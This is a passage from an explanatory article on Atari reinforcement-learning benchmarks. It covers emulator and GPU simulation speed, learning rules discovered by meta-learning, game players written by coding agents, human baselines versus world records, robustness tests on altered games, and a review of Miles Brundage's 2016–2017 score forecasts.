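In the early years, the learning program's own calculations limited training speed more than the emulator did. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that the Stella emulator could run about 7,200 frames a second. With the learning program connected, the rate fell to about 130 actions a second. Each action lasted five frames, so the game ran at about 650 frames a second, or 9% of the emulator's speed. Training one agent on one game usually took one to three days, and the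 paper advises against experimenting with the ALE without a computing cluster.

Ten years later, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, added six improvements to Rainbow and trained it on a good desktop computer. Training on 200 million frames took less than 12 hours, compared with 9.5 days for DQN, and the system's interquartile mean was 740% over 60 games. Since both systems played the same number of frames, the progress came from better methods, faster hardware and a design that uses the hardware well, rather than from extra play.

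The next step was to run the games themselves on graphics chips. Normally, an ordinary processor emulates the game, and the graphics chip running the neural network has to wait for it to send each frame. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019) instead ran thousands of games at once on the graphics chip. One chip produced up to 155 million frames an hour, which had previously required a cluster of ordinary processors. At that speed, DQN's 200 million frames take about 77 minutes to generate.

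The gain from using a graphics card comes from running many games at once, since each game runs more slowly than on an ordinary processor. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) tests a new version of the console on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. A single game of Pong ran at about 2,500 steps a second, compared with 30,200 on a laptop processor. With about 4,096 games at once, the card reached a total of 3 million steps a second.

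Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 of the games to run directly on graphics chips. On one A100, a data-center chip, each of the 15 games they tested ran at a million steps a second or more. The fastest conventional version they compared reached 360,000 steps a second on 128 processor cores. PPO, a standard learning method, trained for 100 million steps in under an hour. If each step is the usual four frames, that is about 77 days of play. At a million steps a second, running the games would take less than two minutes, so the learning probably takes up most of the hour.

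The rewritten games are not exact copies, and they do not yet cover all 57. But PPO's learning curves were similar in the original and rewritten games, and its scores were of the same order of magnitude. Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing remained as hard as before, so faster simulation did not remove the obstacles that had held up earlier systems. Delfosse and colleagues also changed the games after training, for instance by altering an object's appearance or making the game easier. The agents usually scored worse, even in the easier versions. A faster simulator makes this kind of fault easier to find, but more training on the original game is unlikely to correct it.

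### Learning rules found by machine

All the methods discussed so far use learning rules that people designed, such as the Q-learning update. Some researchers have used computation to find the rule itself, which makes it harder to separate better methods from more computing power.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes an early version of this idea. The system developed a learning rule and its own alternative to action values using only toy problems. Agents that used the rule to learn Atari games achieved "non-trivial performance", well short of a record.

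Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger attempt in *disco rl*, the project page for a DeepMind article in *Nature*. A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the update formula. Many agents play different games, and each produces some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent's network should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first updates are useless.

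After the agents have trained for a while, the system measures how well they play. It then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have helped. Over many rounds, the meta-network becomes a better learning rule. The researchers can then use it to train new agents, which start without knowledge of their game, as DQN did.

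The meta-network also learned to use the extra predictions. Some carry information about large upcoming rewards and others about how uncertain the agent's future choices will be, although nobody programmed the system to predict either.

The first finished rule, Disco57, came from training on the 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's summary of the *Nature* article, reports that it achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 (1,386%) on those games, which was higher than that of any earlier rule designed by people. But the system had adjusted the rule to work well on these same games, so the score doesn't measure performance on unseen ones. It is more like DQN's score on Breakout, one of the games DeepMind used to choose DQN's settings.

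Tests on other games are better evidence that the rule is general. Disco57 also worked, unchanged, on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of environments that were not used to discover it. Oh and colleagues then added both sets to the training and obtained a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They reported that results improved as they used more varied environments and more experience for the discovery.

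The project page does not give the total amount of computation used to find the Disco57 rule, but it describes hundreds of agents training in parallel and several techniques for coping with the heavy computation. The number of frames a new agent plays under Disco57 excludes that computation, so the rule can look like purely an improvement in methods.

The same omission affects methods designed by people, because researchers also use play and computation when they try out settings. Dorner mentions OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2. When OpenAI retrained it using the final design, the run took less than a third as long as the original training, during which the developers had kept changing the network. No one has comparable totals for the play and computation used to develop all the Atari methods.

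### Players written by coding agents

In a newer approach, a language model writes a program that plays the game, then revises it based on the results. This replaces training a network to play. The finished player is ordinary code that runs without the language model.

In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and revise code that played three games. For Pong and Breakout, they asked for one function to predict where the ball would go and another to move the paddle. After each short attempt, the model received a record of the program's observations and actions, along with feedback on its score in a longer game, and edited the code. The model inferred some facts about the games from these records, such as the exact position of the right wall.

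| Game | Written program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 in 43 minutes | 20 in 10.1 hours | 19 in 2.4 hours | 15 |
| Breakout | 353 in 1.5 hours | 302 in 26.9 hours | 443 in 3.1 hours | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 in 36 minutes | 1,383 in 26.9 hours | 939 in 5.7 hours | 1,669 |

The programs learned quickly, but they had a lot of help. They received the positions and speeds of objects instead of pixels, and the researchers wrote the starting code, which for Breakout included the strategy of tunneling through the wall. In Pong, the best score was 7 when the model saw only the short attempts and 21 when it also received comments on full games. The times in the table also favor the new approach. Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimized conventional system running 32 copies of the game can score about 450 in Breakout after 33 minutes, which is faster and better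 than their program.

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, gave a coding agent much less guidance and applied it to all 57 games. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs and edit files by itself. Weng used OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.4 model and first tried it on Breakout. The agent located the ball and paddle, then wrote code to predict where the ball would land. After 43,303 steps, less than an hour of play, the program scored 387. It could then keep returning the ball forever, but the ball was stuck in a loop that no longer hit any bricks.

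The agent found this problem by looking at a video and the last few dozen steps of the game. It added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly if no points have arrived for a long time, so the ball bounces off at a new angle. This raised the score to 507. Another rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and some adjustments for the last few bricks brought it to 864, the highest possible score. Training a conventional network to make the same corrections would have required many small changes to its weights.

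For the full test, Weng ran the agent six times on each game, 342 runs in total, without any human help. In half of the runs, the agent could read the console's memory, and in the other half it received only the screen. It was not allowed to train a neural network or look at the games' code. Every frame it used for testing counted towards a limit of 20 million.

After about a million steps, the coding agent's programs had a median of 32% if they read the screen and 26% if they read the memory, both well above PPO's median at that point. After 9.7 million steps, the programs' medians were 81% and 59%, but PPO had caught up, with two versions at 88% and 92% after 10 million. PPO was much better in games such as Atlantis and Road Runner, and the programs did relatively well in Asterix and Skiing.

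Equal numbers of steps may not represent equal amounts of play in this comparison. Weng's programs acted on every frame, whereas PPO usually acts on every fourth. If the PPO versions also acted on every fourth frame here, they had played about four times as long, which makes the agent's result more impressive.

By Dorner's measure, however, the agent was not especially efficient. It needed 9.7 million frames to reach 81%, close to DQN's median of 79%, which Rainbow had matched in 2017 after 7 million frames. The agent's task was also easier in one respect, because the games never repeated an action at random, so a program could rely on a fixed sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best program scored 400 points by playing back 86 prepared moves without reacting to what happened.

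Counting only frames also leaves out most of what the coding agent used. Weng does not include the computation the language model needed to process records and videos and write code. The model was also probably trained on text about many of these games, unlike a network that starts with random weights. The results come from a personal blog, though Weng has published the programs and instructions for rerunning them.

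Experiments with other games suggest that this approach mainly moves the cost to an earlier stage. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete players for 16 text games, revising each program about 89 times on average. GPT-5.2, playing directly with a high level of reasoning, beat the written programs in five games, lost to them in three and tied in eight. The finished programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) divides the work similarly for games that do not wait for the player. The language model revises the program between attempts, and the program then chooses an action every 200 milliseconds by itself.

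A simple search can outperform a coding agent. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares Codex, using GPT-5.5, with a search program that builds short rules and tests huge numbers of them. In a set of small games, the search did substantially better, running on a single laptop without a language model. The coding agent tested far fewer candidates and often settled too early on one approach. The best results came from having the agent design a program's overall structure and the search fill in the details. This combination tested about a tenth as many candidates as the search alone.

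## Is the human baseline a fair measure of human skill?

The tester behind the human baseline practiced each game for only about two hours and had five minutes per episode. Grace looked online for high scores in a few of the games and easily found better ones. She suspects the tester was not a top player, but says the short episodes may explain some of the difference. In a 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues, complete novices reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games. An agent can therefore beat the baseline and still play much worse than a good human player.

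### World records as the standard

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using human world records as the baseline instead. They took the records from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game high scores, which had one for all of their 61 games except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis. On the usual scale, where the tester is at 100%, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean is 99,300%. Rainbow's median of 223% is superhuman by the tester's standard but far below the median world record.

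Their scale keeps random play at 0% and puts the record at 100%:

record-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (world record − random score)

Suppose random play scores 0 in some game, the tester scores 1,000 and the record is 44,000. An agent with 2,000 points gets 200% on the old tester-based scale and 4.5% on the new record-based one. Rainbow's published scores drop similarly, to a median of 4.2% on the new scale, and exceed the record in only two games.

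Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained Rainbow under a stricter set of rules called SABER and got a median of 2.83%. They also built an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, which estimates the distribution of future rewards more flexibly. It beat four records, but its median was only 3.13%, meaning that in half of the games it covered no more than about 3% of the distance between random play and the record. These figures come from a single training run for most games, although five runs on each of 14 games gave fairly stable results.

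Some failures came from what the agents were learning to maximize. Rainbow counts every gain in points as +1, so a strike in Bowling is worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In River Raid, the player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect it and fly for longer. The agents did not learn the value of collecting fuel and died early. In Bank Heist, an agent found a bonus that reappears whenever the level changes and spent the rest of its training collecting it.

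### How the rules change a score

SABER extends the 2017 recommendations by Machado and colleagues, which include using sticky actions. The emulator normally responds to the same moves in exactly the same way, so an agent can get a high score by memorizing a sequence without reacting to the screen. With sticky actions, each move has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous action, so a memorized list of 20 different moves gets through intact only about once in 315 attempts. Machado and colleagues found that this drastically reduced the scores of a method that exploited the predictability but did not hurt DQN, which reacts to the screen.

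Another recommendation is that training should not treat each lost life as the end of an attempt. DQN and Rainbow did this, although the player has several lives in most of the games. It teaches an agent to avoid dying, which Toromanoff and colleagues consider an unfair advantage over agents that learn only from the real end of the game. It can also hurt an agent's performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, it sharply reduced the score of an agent with a novelty bonus.

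SABER also requires agents to choose among all 18 joystick actions. When Toromanoff and colleagues applied these three rules together, with games limited to 30 minutes, Rainbow's median dropped from 4.20% to 2.61%. This drop of about 1.6 percentage points is almost as large as the improvement from all the repairs that turned DQN into Rainbow, which was about 1.8 points on this scale under equal rules. Some of the drop may also come from the reporting, because SABER averages 100 consecutive games during training, whereas Rainbow's original scores came from the best version of the agent.

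The time limit for each game also matters. Earlier researchers used limits of five or 30 minutes. SABER effectively removes the limit, ending a game early only if the agent goes five minutes without any reward.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Records beaten | Rainbow-IQN, median | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
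| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

In an easy game such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. A 30-minute limit also hides differences between good agents. Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN scored almost the same in Atlantis because all three were still alive when time ran out. People set many of the world records in sessions of several hours, so an agent with a 30-minute limit often cannot match them.

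Longer games also exposed faults in the software. BattleZone sometimes froze, and 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which the emulator reports to the agent as a loss of a million points. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent may appear better.

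### What the baseline does well

World records are also a problematic standard, because a record is the best single game that anyone has reported, while an agent's score is usually an average over many games. The record holder may also have played for hours on a real console. DeepMind compared its tester with DQN on more equal terms, except that DQN had 38 days of practice.

A baseline also has to stay the same for new results to be comparable with old ones. If the baseline is a world record, every agent's percentage falls whenever a player breaks it, even though no agent has become worse. The tester's scores have been more stable, but DeepMind's own articles contain two different human scores for Montezuma's Revenge.

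The choice of scale hardly matters when comparing two agents in one game. Both scales subtract the same random score and divide by a fixed number, so the agent with more points is ahead on either. The choice can change a ranking over many games, as it did for the median scores of MuZero and GDI-H3. The human baseline is good enough for tracking progress within a game, but it becomes a problem when researchers describe a score above 100% as "superhuman".

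### Agents that beat world records

Fan calculated means of 126% of the record for Agent57 and 154% for GDI-H3, which suggests that these later agents did much better against the records than Rainbow. But a mean can be high even if an agent beats few records. An agent that scored 20 times the record in three games and half the record in the other 54 would have a mean of 153%. This is why Toromanoff and colleagues capped games with unlimited scores at 200% of the record when they calculated means.

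Counting beaten records avoids this problem. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* that their agent had beaten human world records in 24 of the 57 games (42%) after 1 billion frames per game, or about six months of play. Agent57 had trained on about 100 times as many frames.

Their method changes how an agent chooses between ways of playing. Agent57's controller picks one of 32 policies for each attempt. The newer agent has only three, but its controller can mix them in any proportion. Suppose the policies would fire with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and the controller gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent then fires with a probability of

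0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 59%

The controller also sets how random each policy is. Like Agent57's controller, it learns from the scores of earlier attempts. When the developers replaced the controller's choices with random ones, performance fell significantly.

On the tester's scale, the agent's mean was 10,078%. Its median was 1,934% when the developers used Agent57's method of reporting the highest score reached during training. They describe this as higher than Agent57's median of 1,933%, but the two are practically equal.

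The count of 24 depends on which records the developers used. Fan and colleagues cite two lists, one by Toromanoff and colleagues and one that Danijar Hafner's group published with DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer system. *GDI* (2021), which introduced GDI-H3, cites the same two. Fan, who worked on both agents, calls these lists partial and says that his own review completes them for all 57 games. Much of the count is therefore probably based on scores copied from Twin Galaxies in 2019 or earlier. If players have since beaten some of those records, the agent may hold fewer than 24.

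Test conditions may also explain some of the difference between Fan and colleagues' 24 records and Rainbow-IQN's four, because Fan and colleagues prepared the games the same way Agent57's developers did. However, counting records can understate an agent's skill in games with a maximum score. The maximum in Pong is 21, so an agent can only tie a person who has already scored that.

### Small changes to a familiar game

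Both standards test an agent on the game it trained on, so a high score can't show whether the agent has learned the game's rules and goals or a narrower trick that happens to work in that version.

One way to test what an agent has learned is to change the game after training. Some cartridges have built-in settings for game mode and difficulty, which ALE can use. In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues showed that DQN agents did not carry their skill over to harder versions of their games. But people also score less when a game gets harder, so a drop in score is difficult to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same.

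Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. HackAtari can hold the opponent still while the ball is moving towards the agent, until the agent has returned it. This would barely affect a person who watches the ball. HackAtari includes more than 224 such variations, covering over 33 games.

Blüml and colleagues took agents trained on 200 million frames of the normal games and tested them on the new versions without further training. The table gives typical scores before and after the change for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, a distributed system with a more complex network.

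| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway | all cars have stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
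| Frostbite | ice floes are lined up and do not move | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders | shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random score from each result, then calculate the relative change. Random play scores about −20.4 in normal Pong. If it scores the same in the altered version, DQN falls from 39.4 points above random to 5.4, a loss of 86%.

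The Pong result suggests that the agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle. That paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's position and play almost perfectly. Other researchers had missed this when they used maps of the screen areas that influence an agent's decisions, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that understood the game.

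In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who tries to reach her joey and also earns points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys and coconuts, she can walk to the joey safely, but all three agents scored almost nothing. They had apparently learned to collect points from the monkeys but learned little about how to reach the joey.

Scores did not drop in every case. In Breakout, DQN and PPO did slightly better when all the bricks were red, but failed when the paddle and ball were red. In Space Invaders, moving the shields had little effect on PPO, but shifting them by one pixel, which people often don't notice, lowered DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. IMPALA kept most of its score in Pong and Space Invaders and improved slightly in Freeway. Some variations also change how many points are available, so a large change in score does not always mean an equally large change in skill.

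### People and agents on the altered games

To check that the changes did not make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played the normal version for 15 minutes and then played an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Even there, people lost less than any of the agents. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

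The experiment somewhat exaggerates the human advantage. The human players all played the altered version last, after more practice, although fatigue may have lowered their scores. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. And they had a lifetime of experience with objects that change color or stop moving, whereas each agent had been trained on only one version of one game. Nothing in an agent's training data favored tracking the ball over tracking the opponent's paddle. The experiment is good evidence that agents' skill doesn't transfer immediately, but it doesn't show how quickly they would recover with a little more training.

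Giving an agent information about objects helps it cope with some changes to a game. One version of PPO received images with the moving objects marked and the background removed. Its score dropped from 94 to 80 when its boxer turned red, while ordinary PPO's dropped from 99 to −1. In Pong with the motionless opponent, the object-based version's score dropped from 18 to 12. SCoBots, agents that use decision trees based on the objects in the game, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most of the object-based agents still did badly when the gameplay changed.

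The newest results, from the rewritten games in JAXtari, support the same conclusion. Rewriting the games let Delfosse and colleagues make changes that are impossible through the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They can also turn a bonus into a penalty, but an agent that kept collecting it would only be following the old rules. They warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score is not always evidence of a shortcut. They did not test people on these versions.

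Other researchers have started to use altered games as a routine check. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 Atari games and then tests them on HackAtari versions. Routine use may gradually make the test less informative, because developers can adjust their methods to the published variations, as they can to the 57 games.

### Which claims each standard supports

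Whether the PPO agent in the Breakout experiment is better than humans at the game depends on the standard. It scored 391, which is 1,293% on the tester's scale but less than half of the game's maximum of 864. With a red paddle and ball, it scored 4, or 8% on the tester's scale.

A score above the baseline is evidence that an agent plays better than someone with about two hours of practice. That is a reasonable standard for the forecasts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which were about "professional game testers". Showing that an agent plays better than an expert requires comparing its scores with expert scores, such as world records, under similar time limits. The best documented count of games that meet this higher standard is 24 of the 57.

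Neither comparison supports the claim that an agent understands a game as a person does. An agent with that understanding would at least keep its score when the game changes in ways that people handle easily. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on such changes, and the agents mostly failed, including many that had far exceeded the human baseline. The tests did not include Agent57, MuZero or the agent with 24 records, so how well the highest-scoring systems would perform is unknown.

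## How well did extrapolated score trends predict 2016 and 2017?

The simplest way to forecast a score is to plot the best results so far and extend the line. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and the pace of AI progress, first tried this method in 2016. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he graded several Atari predictions he had made this way a year earlier.

### Two lines on a graph

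In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best mean and the best median score that any single method had reached across several dozen games. He extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. If the median rises from 100% to 150% in one year, the straight line adds another 50 points each year, giving 200% and then 250%, while the exponential curve multiplies the score by 1.5 each year, giving 225% and then 338%. The two forecasts are close at first, so a short-term forecaster can give a range that covers both.

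In May he wrote that if progress was fairly predictable, the best median on tests that begin with a random period of inactivity would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year. Shortly before, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reported that adding prioritized replay to Double DQN raised the median over the 57 games from 111% to 128% and the mean from 418% to 551%. Much of that mean comes from one game, Video Pinball.

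In January 2017, Brundage judged his forecast about right. Two new DeepMind papers had results roughly at the bottom and top of the range he had read off his graph. His later figures are less favorable. In his 2018 review, he put the best median of 2016 at about 150% for methods that used the same settings in every game, which is below his range. He put it at about 250% for methods whose developers tuned the settings for each game, which breaks the usual rule. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* also lists a 2016 combination of prioritized replay and a dueling network at 172%, which is still below the range.

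The tuned system was probably UNREAL, which is related to A3C. Its median was 250% when attempts started from points in human games. Under the starting rule Brundage specified, the same comparison lists a median of 331%, well above his range. The best result of 2016 was therefore below, at the top of, or above his range, depending on rules that his one-sentence forecast only partly stated.

### The forecasts for 2017

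Brundage made his 2017 forecasts more carefully and gave each a probability. He now suspected that the median score was growing exponentially, because the highest so far lay near the upper curve.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Brundage's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | true |
| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | true |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | true |
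| Score above 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | false |
| A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data | 70% | true |

The two median forecasts overlap. Together they give a 60% chance of a median between 400% and 500%, a 20% chance of one between 300% and 400%, and a 20% chance of anything else. Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, who had led the 2013 article on the ALE, to help judge the results.

Ape-X, announced only recently, settled both median forecasts with 434%. Rainbow had reached 223% in October, although Brundage thought that longer training or a few more improvements might have taken it to 300%. He excluded UNREAL because of its tuned settings. If he had accepted its 331%, the wider forecast would have been true before the year began. But the high score that made him suspect exponential growth was probably UNREAL's, so his trend seems to have included a result that he excluded from grading.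 The median had to double from 150% within a year just to enter the range.

The mean forecast has weaker support. The best mean at the end of 2016 was 877%, so it had to grow by at least 71% to exceed 1,500%. Brundage links to *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) as an example of a mean above 1,500%, but a later version of that paper lists 633% as its highest mean. He may have relied on figures that were later changed.

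Ape-X probably met the mean forecast anyway. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) lists Ape-X's scores in 13 games, from Alien to Chopper Command, with play starting from points in human games. They average about 17 times the human scores, which suggests a mean above 1,500%. But several of these games have unusually high scores, so the mean over all 57 could be lower.

### A year early on Montezuma's Revenge

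Brundage's probability of 70% did not look reckless when he made the forecast. The agent with the count-based novelty bonus already averaged 79% of the tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge, and one of its runs had consistently reached 151%. But in 2017 the next method of this kind raised the average only to 85%.

Brundage had not said whether an average or a single run would count. If one good run had been enough, this forecast too would have been true before he made it. He marked it false because he judged that researchers usually report averages.

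Two systems passed the human average on the game in 2018. Ape-X DQfD, the system in *Observe and Look Further*, reached 673% with the help of human demonstrations, and random network distillation passed the average without them. So Brundage was wrong by about a year. Progress on this game came in jumps, and a trend line through the earlier averages would not have predicted this one either.

### How much data did A3C use?

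UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as A3C. Brundage extrapolated from this recent improvement and forecast that learning speed would double again, so that some agent would match A3C's score with a twentieth of its data. He and Bellemare concluded that Rainbow had done this, but they had trouble finding out how much data A3C had used.

Brundage took 5% of Rainbow's 200 million frames and saw on a graph that Rainbow had passed A3C's score by then. Bellemare first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames, in which case Rainbow seemed to have needed 7% to 8% as many, slightly over the 5% limit. He then compared several published results and estimated that A3C had used about 1 billion frames. This fits A3C's hardware, since 16 processor cores each producing 180 frames a second would generate 995 million frames in its four days of training. With that total, Rainbow was easily within the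 5% limit.

*Noisy Networks for Exploration* trained a version of A3C for 320 million frames and reached a median score of 80%. Rainbow reached 79% after 7 million frames, about 2% as many. The comparison is not exact, because the original A3C had a median of 117% under a different starting rule, but the prediction still seems to have come true.

### Bellemare's objection

Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results but objected to using them to measure progress in AI technology. Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, so its score partly reflected the resources available to researchers. He believed that, "comparing compute-for-compute", neither the median forecasts nor the mean forecast had come true.

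The training details in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* show how large the difference was. In January 2017, Brundage had compared systems by counting a graphics chip as five ordinary processors. If one processor core is the unit, the same conversion gives these totals for each game:

| System | Frames | Hardware | Days | Core-days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 1 graphics chip | 9.5 | 48 | 79% |
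| Rainbow | 200 million | 1 graphics chip | 10 | 50 | 223% |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 376 cores, 1 graphics chip | 5 | 1,905 | 434% |

Rainbow nearly tripled DQN's median score with about the same resources. Ape-X roughly doubled Rainbow's with 38 times as much processing and 114 times as much play. The processing ratio depends heavily on how many cores a graphics chip counts as, and falls to about four if the number is 50. The difference in play remains, and it mattered in tests of Ape-X on six games. Performance consistently improved as the number of actors rose from 8 to 256 while the number of learning updates stayed the same.

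Ape-X was still a technical advance because its design let it learn from so much play, and Bellemare himself acknowledged that there was a case for making these methods work on large distributed systems. But someone who read the forecasts as predictions about better learning methods would have been misled. Brundage accepted this point but kept the verdicts because the forecasts, as he had written them, set no limit on resources.

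A trend based on equal amounts of play would have given a different forecast. At the rate Dorner later found for 200 million frames, a doubling every 23 months, DQN's 79% in February 2015 would grow to about 220% by the end of 2017, almost exactly Rainbow's score. This is hindsight, since Dorner's data include Rainbow, but it shows how far apart the trends with and without a limit on play already were. MuZero did pass 300% under the same limit in 2019, though its planning takes extra computation.

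### What the objection does to the Brier score

The table shows the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, first using Brundage's verdicts and then with the median and mean forecasts counted as false.

| Forecast | Probability | As graded | With equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300% to 500% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Median of 400% to 500% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mean of 1,500% to 4,000% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
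| Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Efficient learning | 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.19 | 0.39 |

A score of 0.19 is somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, and 0.39 is much worse. The two columns cover the same games and systems, and differ only in whether a system may use unlimited resources.

The change is so large partly because the forecasts are not independent. The decision about Ape-X changes the outcomes of both median forecasts and probably the mean forecast, out of only five forecasts in total. With so few forecasts, neither score is strong evidence about Brundage's skill.

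A forecast without a resource limit is partly a prediction of the richest laboratory's spending. That spending can be worth predicting, for example to estimate when a capability will first exist, but a forecast about methods should state a limit, such as 200 million frames per game on a single graphics chip. The efficiency forecast did limit the data, so Bellemare's objection does not affect it, although A3C's unknown frame count made the forecast hard to grade.

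Brundage also made forecasts about other areas of AI that year. He correctly predicted that there would be no human-level AI (95%), that no person would defeat the Go program AlphaGo (90%), and that AI would be superhuman in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks (60%). He wrongly predicted that there would be an impressive result in transfer learning, or carrying skills from one task to another (70%), that speech recognition would be essentially solved (60%), and that deep learning would reach the top three in a StarCraft tournament (60%).

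He calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for twelve forecasts, but these six and the five on Atari make eleven. The twelfth term in his sum matches a 60% forecast about which techniques would help transfer learning. He says he left that forecast out because it depended on the transfer-learning forecast that failed. Without that term, the score is 0.21.

Brundage called his result slightly better than chance. Probabilities this close to 50% cannot be expected to score much better than that. If his eleven probabilities had been exactly right, the expected Brier score would have been 0.19. The probabilities add up to 7.75, so he should have expected seven or eight correct forecasts, and he got seven.

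### Trends, hunches and optimism

Brundage concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those from gut feeling, the opinions of a few experts or the popularity of a research area. This holds if his verdicts on which forecasts came true are right. For the three trend forecasts, two of median scores and one of mean scores, the average squared gap between probability and outcome was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the other eight forecasts. If those three are marked false, their average rises to 0.45, which is worse than the other eight. The success of his trend lines depended on laboratories continuing to increase the resources they used.

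He attributed two of his errors, about Montezuma's Revenge and speech recognition, to trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI. Many of the people he talked to worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected fast progress. He resolved to seek out more skeptics. He had also done better in areas he knew well, such as Atari research, than in speech recognition.

All of Brundage's errors overestimated progress. Some of the forecasts could only fail in that direction, since a prediction that a score will exceed 120% is wrong only if the score turns out lower. Brundage considered it riskier to underestimate technical progress than to overestimate it, so he did not want to correct fully for these errors. But he saw enough real errors to become less confident in his own short-term forecasts and in those of people who had never checked theirs.

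### The median after 2017

The same kind of extrapolation would have been far too cautious for 2018. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al.) reports that R2D2, which appeared that September, quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 games and was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of them.

The next table extends a straight line and an exponential curve through two points, DQN's 79% in February 2015 and Ape-X's 434% at the end of 2017. The exponential curve doubles about every 14 months. The last column gives the highest median any of the leading systems had reached by then.

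| End of year | Straight line | Exponential curve | Highest median so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 560% | 790% | 1,936% (R2D2) |
| 2019 | 680% | 1,440% | 2,382% (MuZero) |
| 2020 | 810% | 2,640% | 2,382% |
| 2021 | 940% | 4,810% | 2,382% |
| 2023 | 1,190% | 16,000% | 2,382% |

Scores were well above both trends for two years and then stopped rising. Agent57 in 2020 and the 2023 agent that beat 24 world records both scored just below 2,000%. By the end of 2023, the exponential curve was nearly seven times too high. The straight line was still too low and would not reach MuZero's score until 2033.

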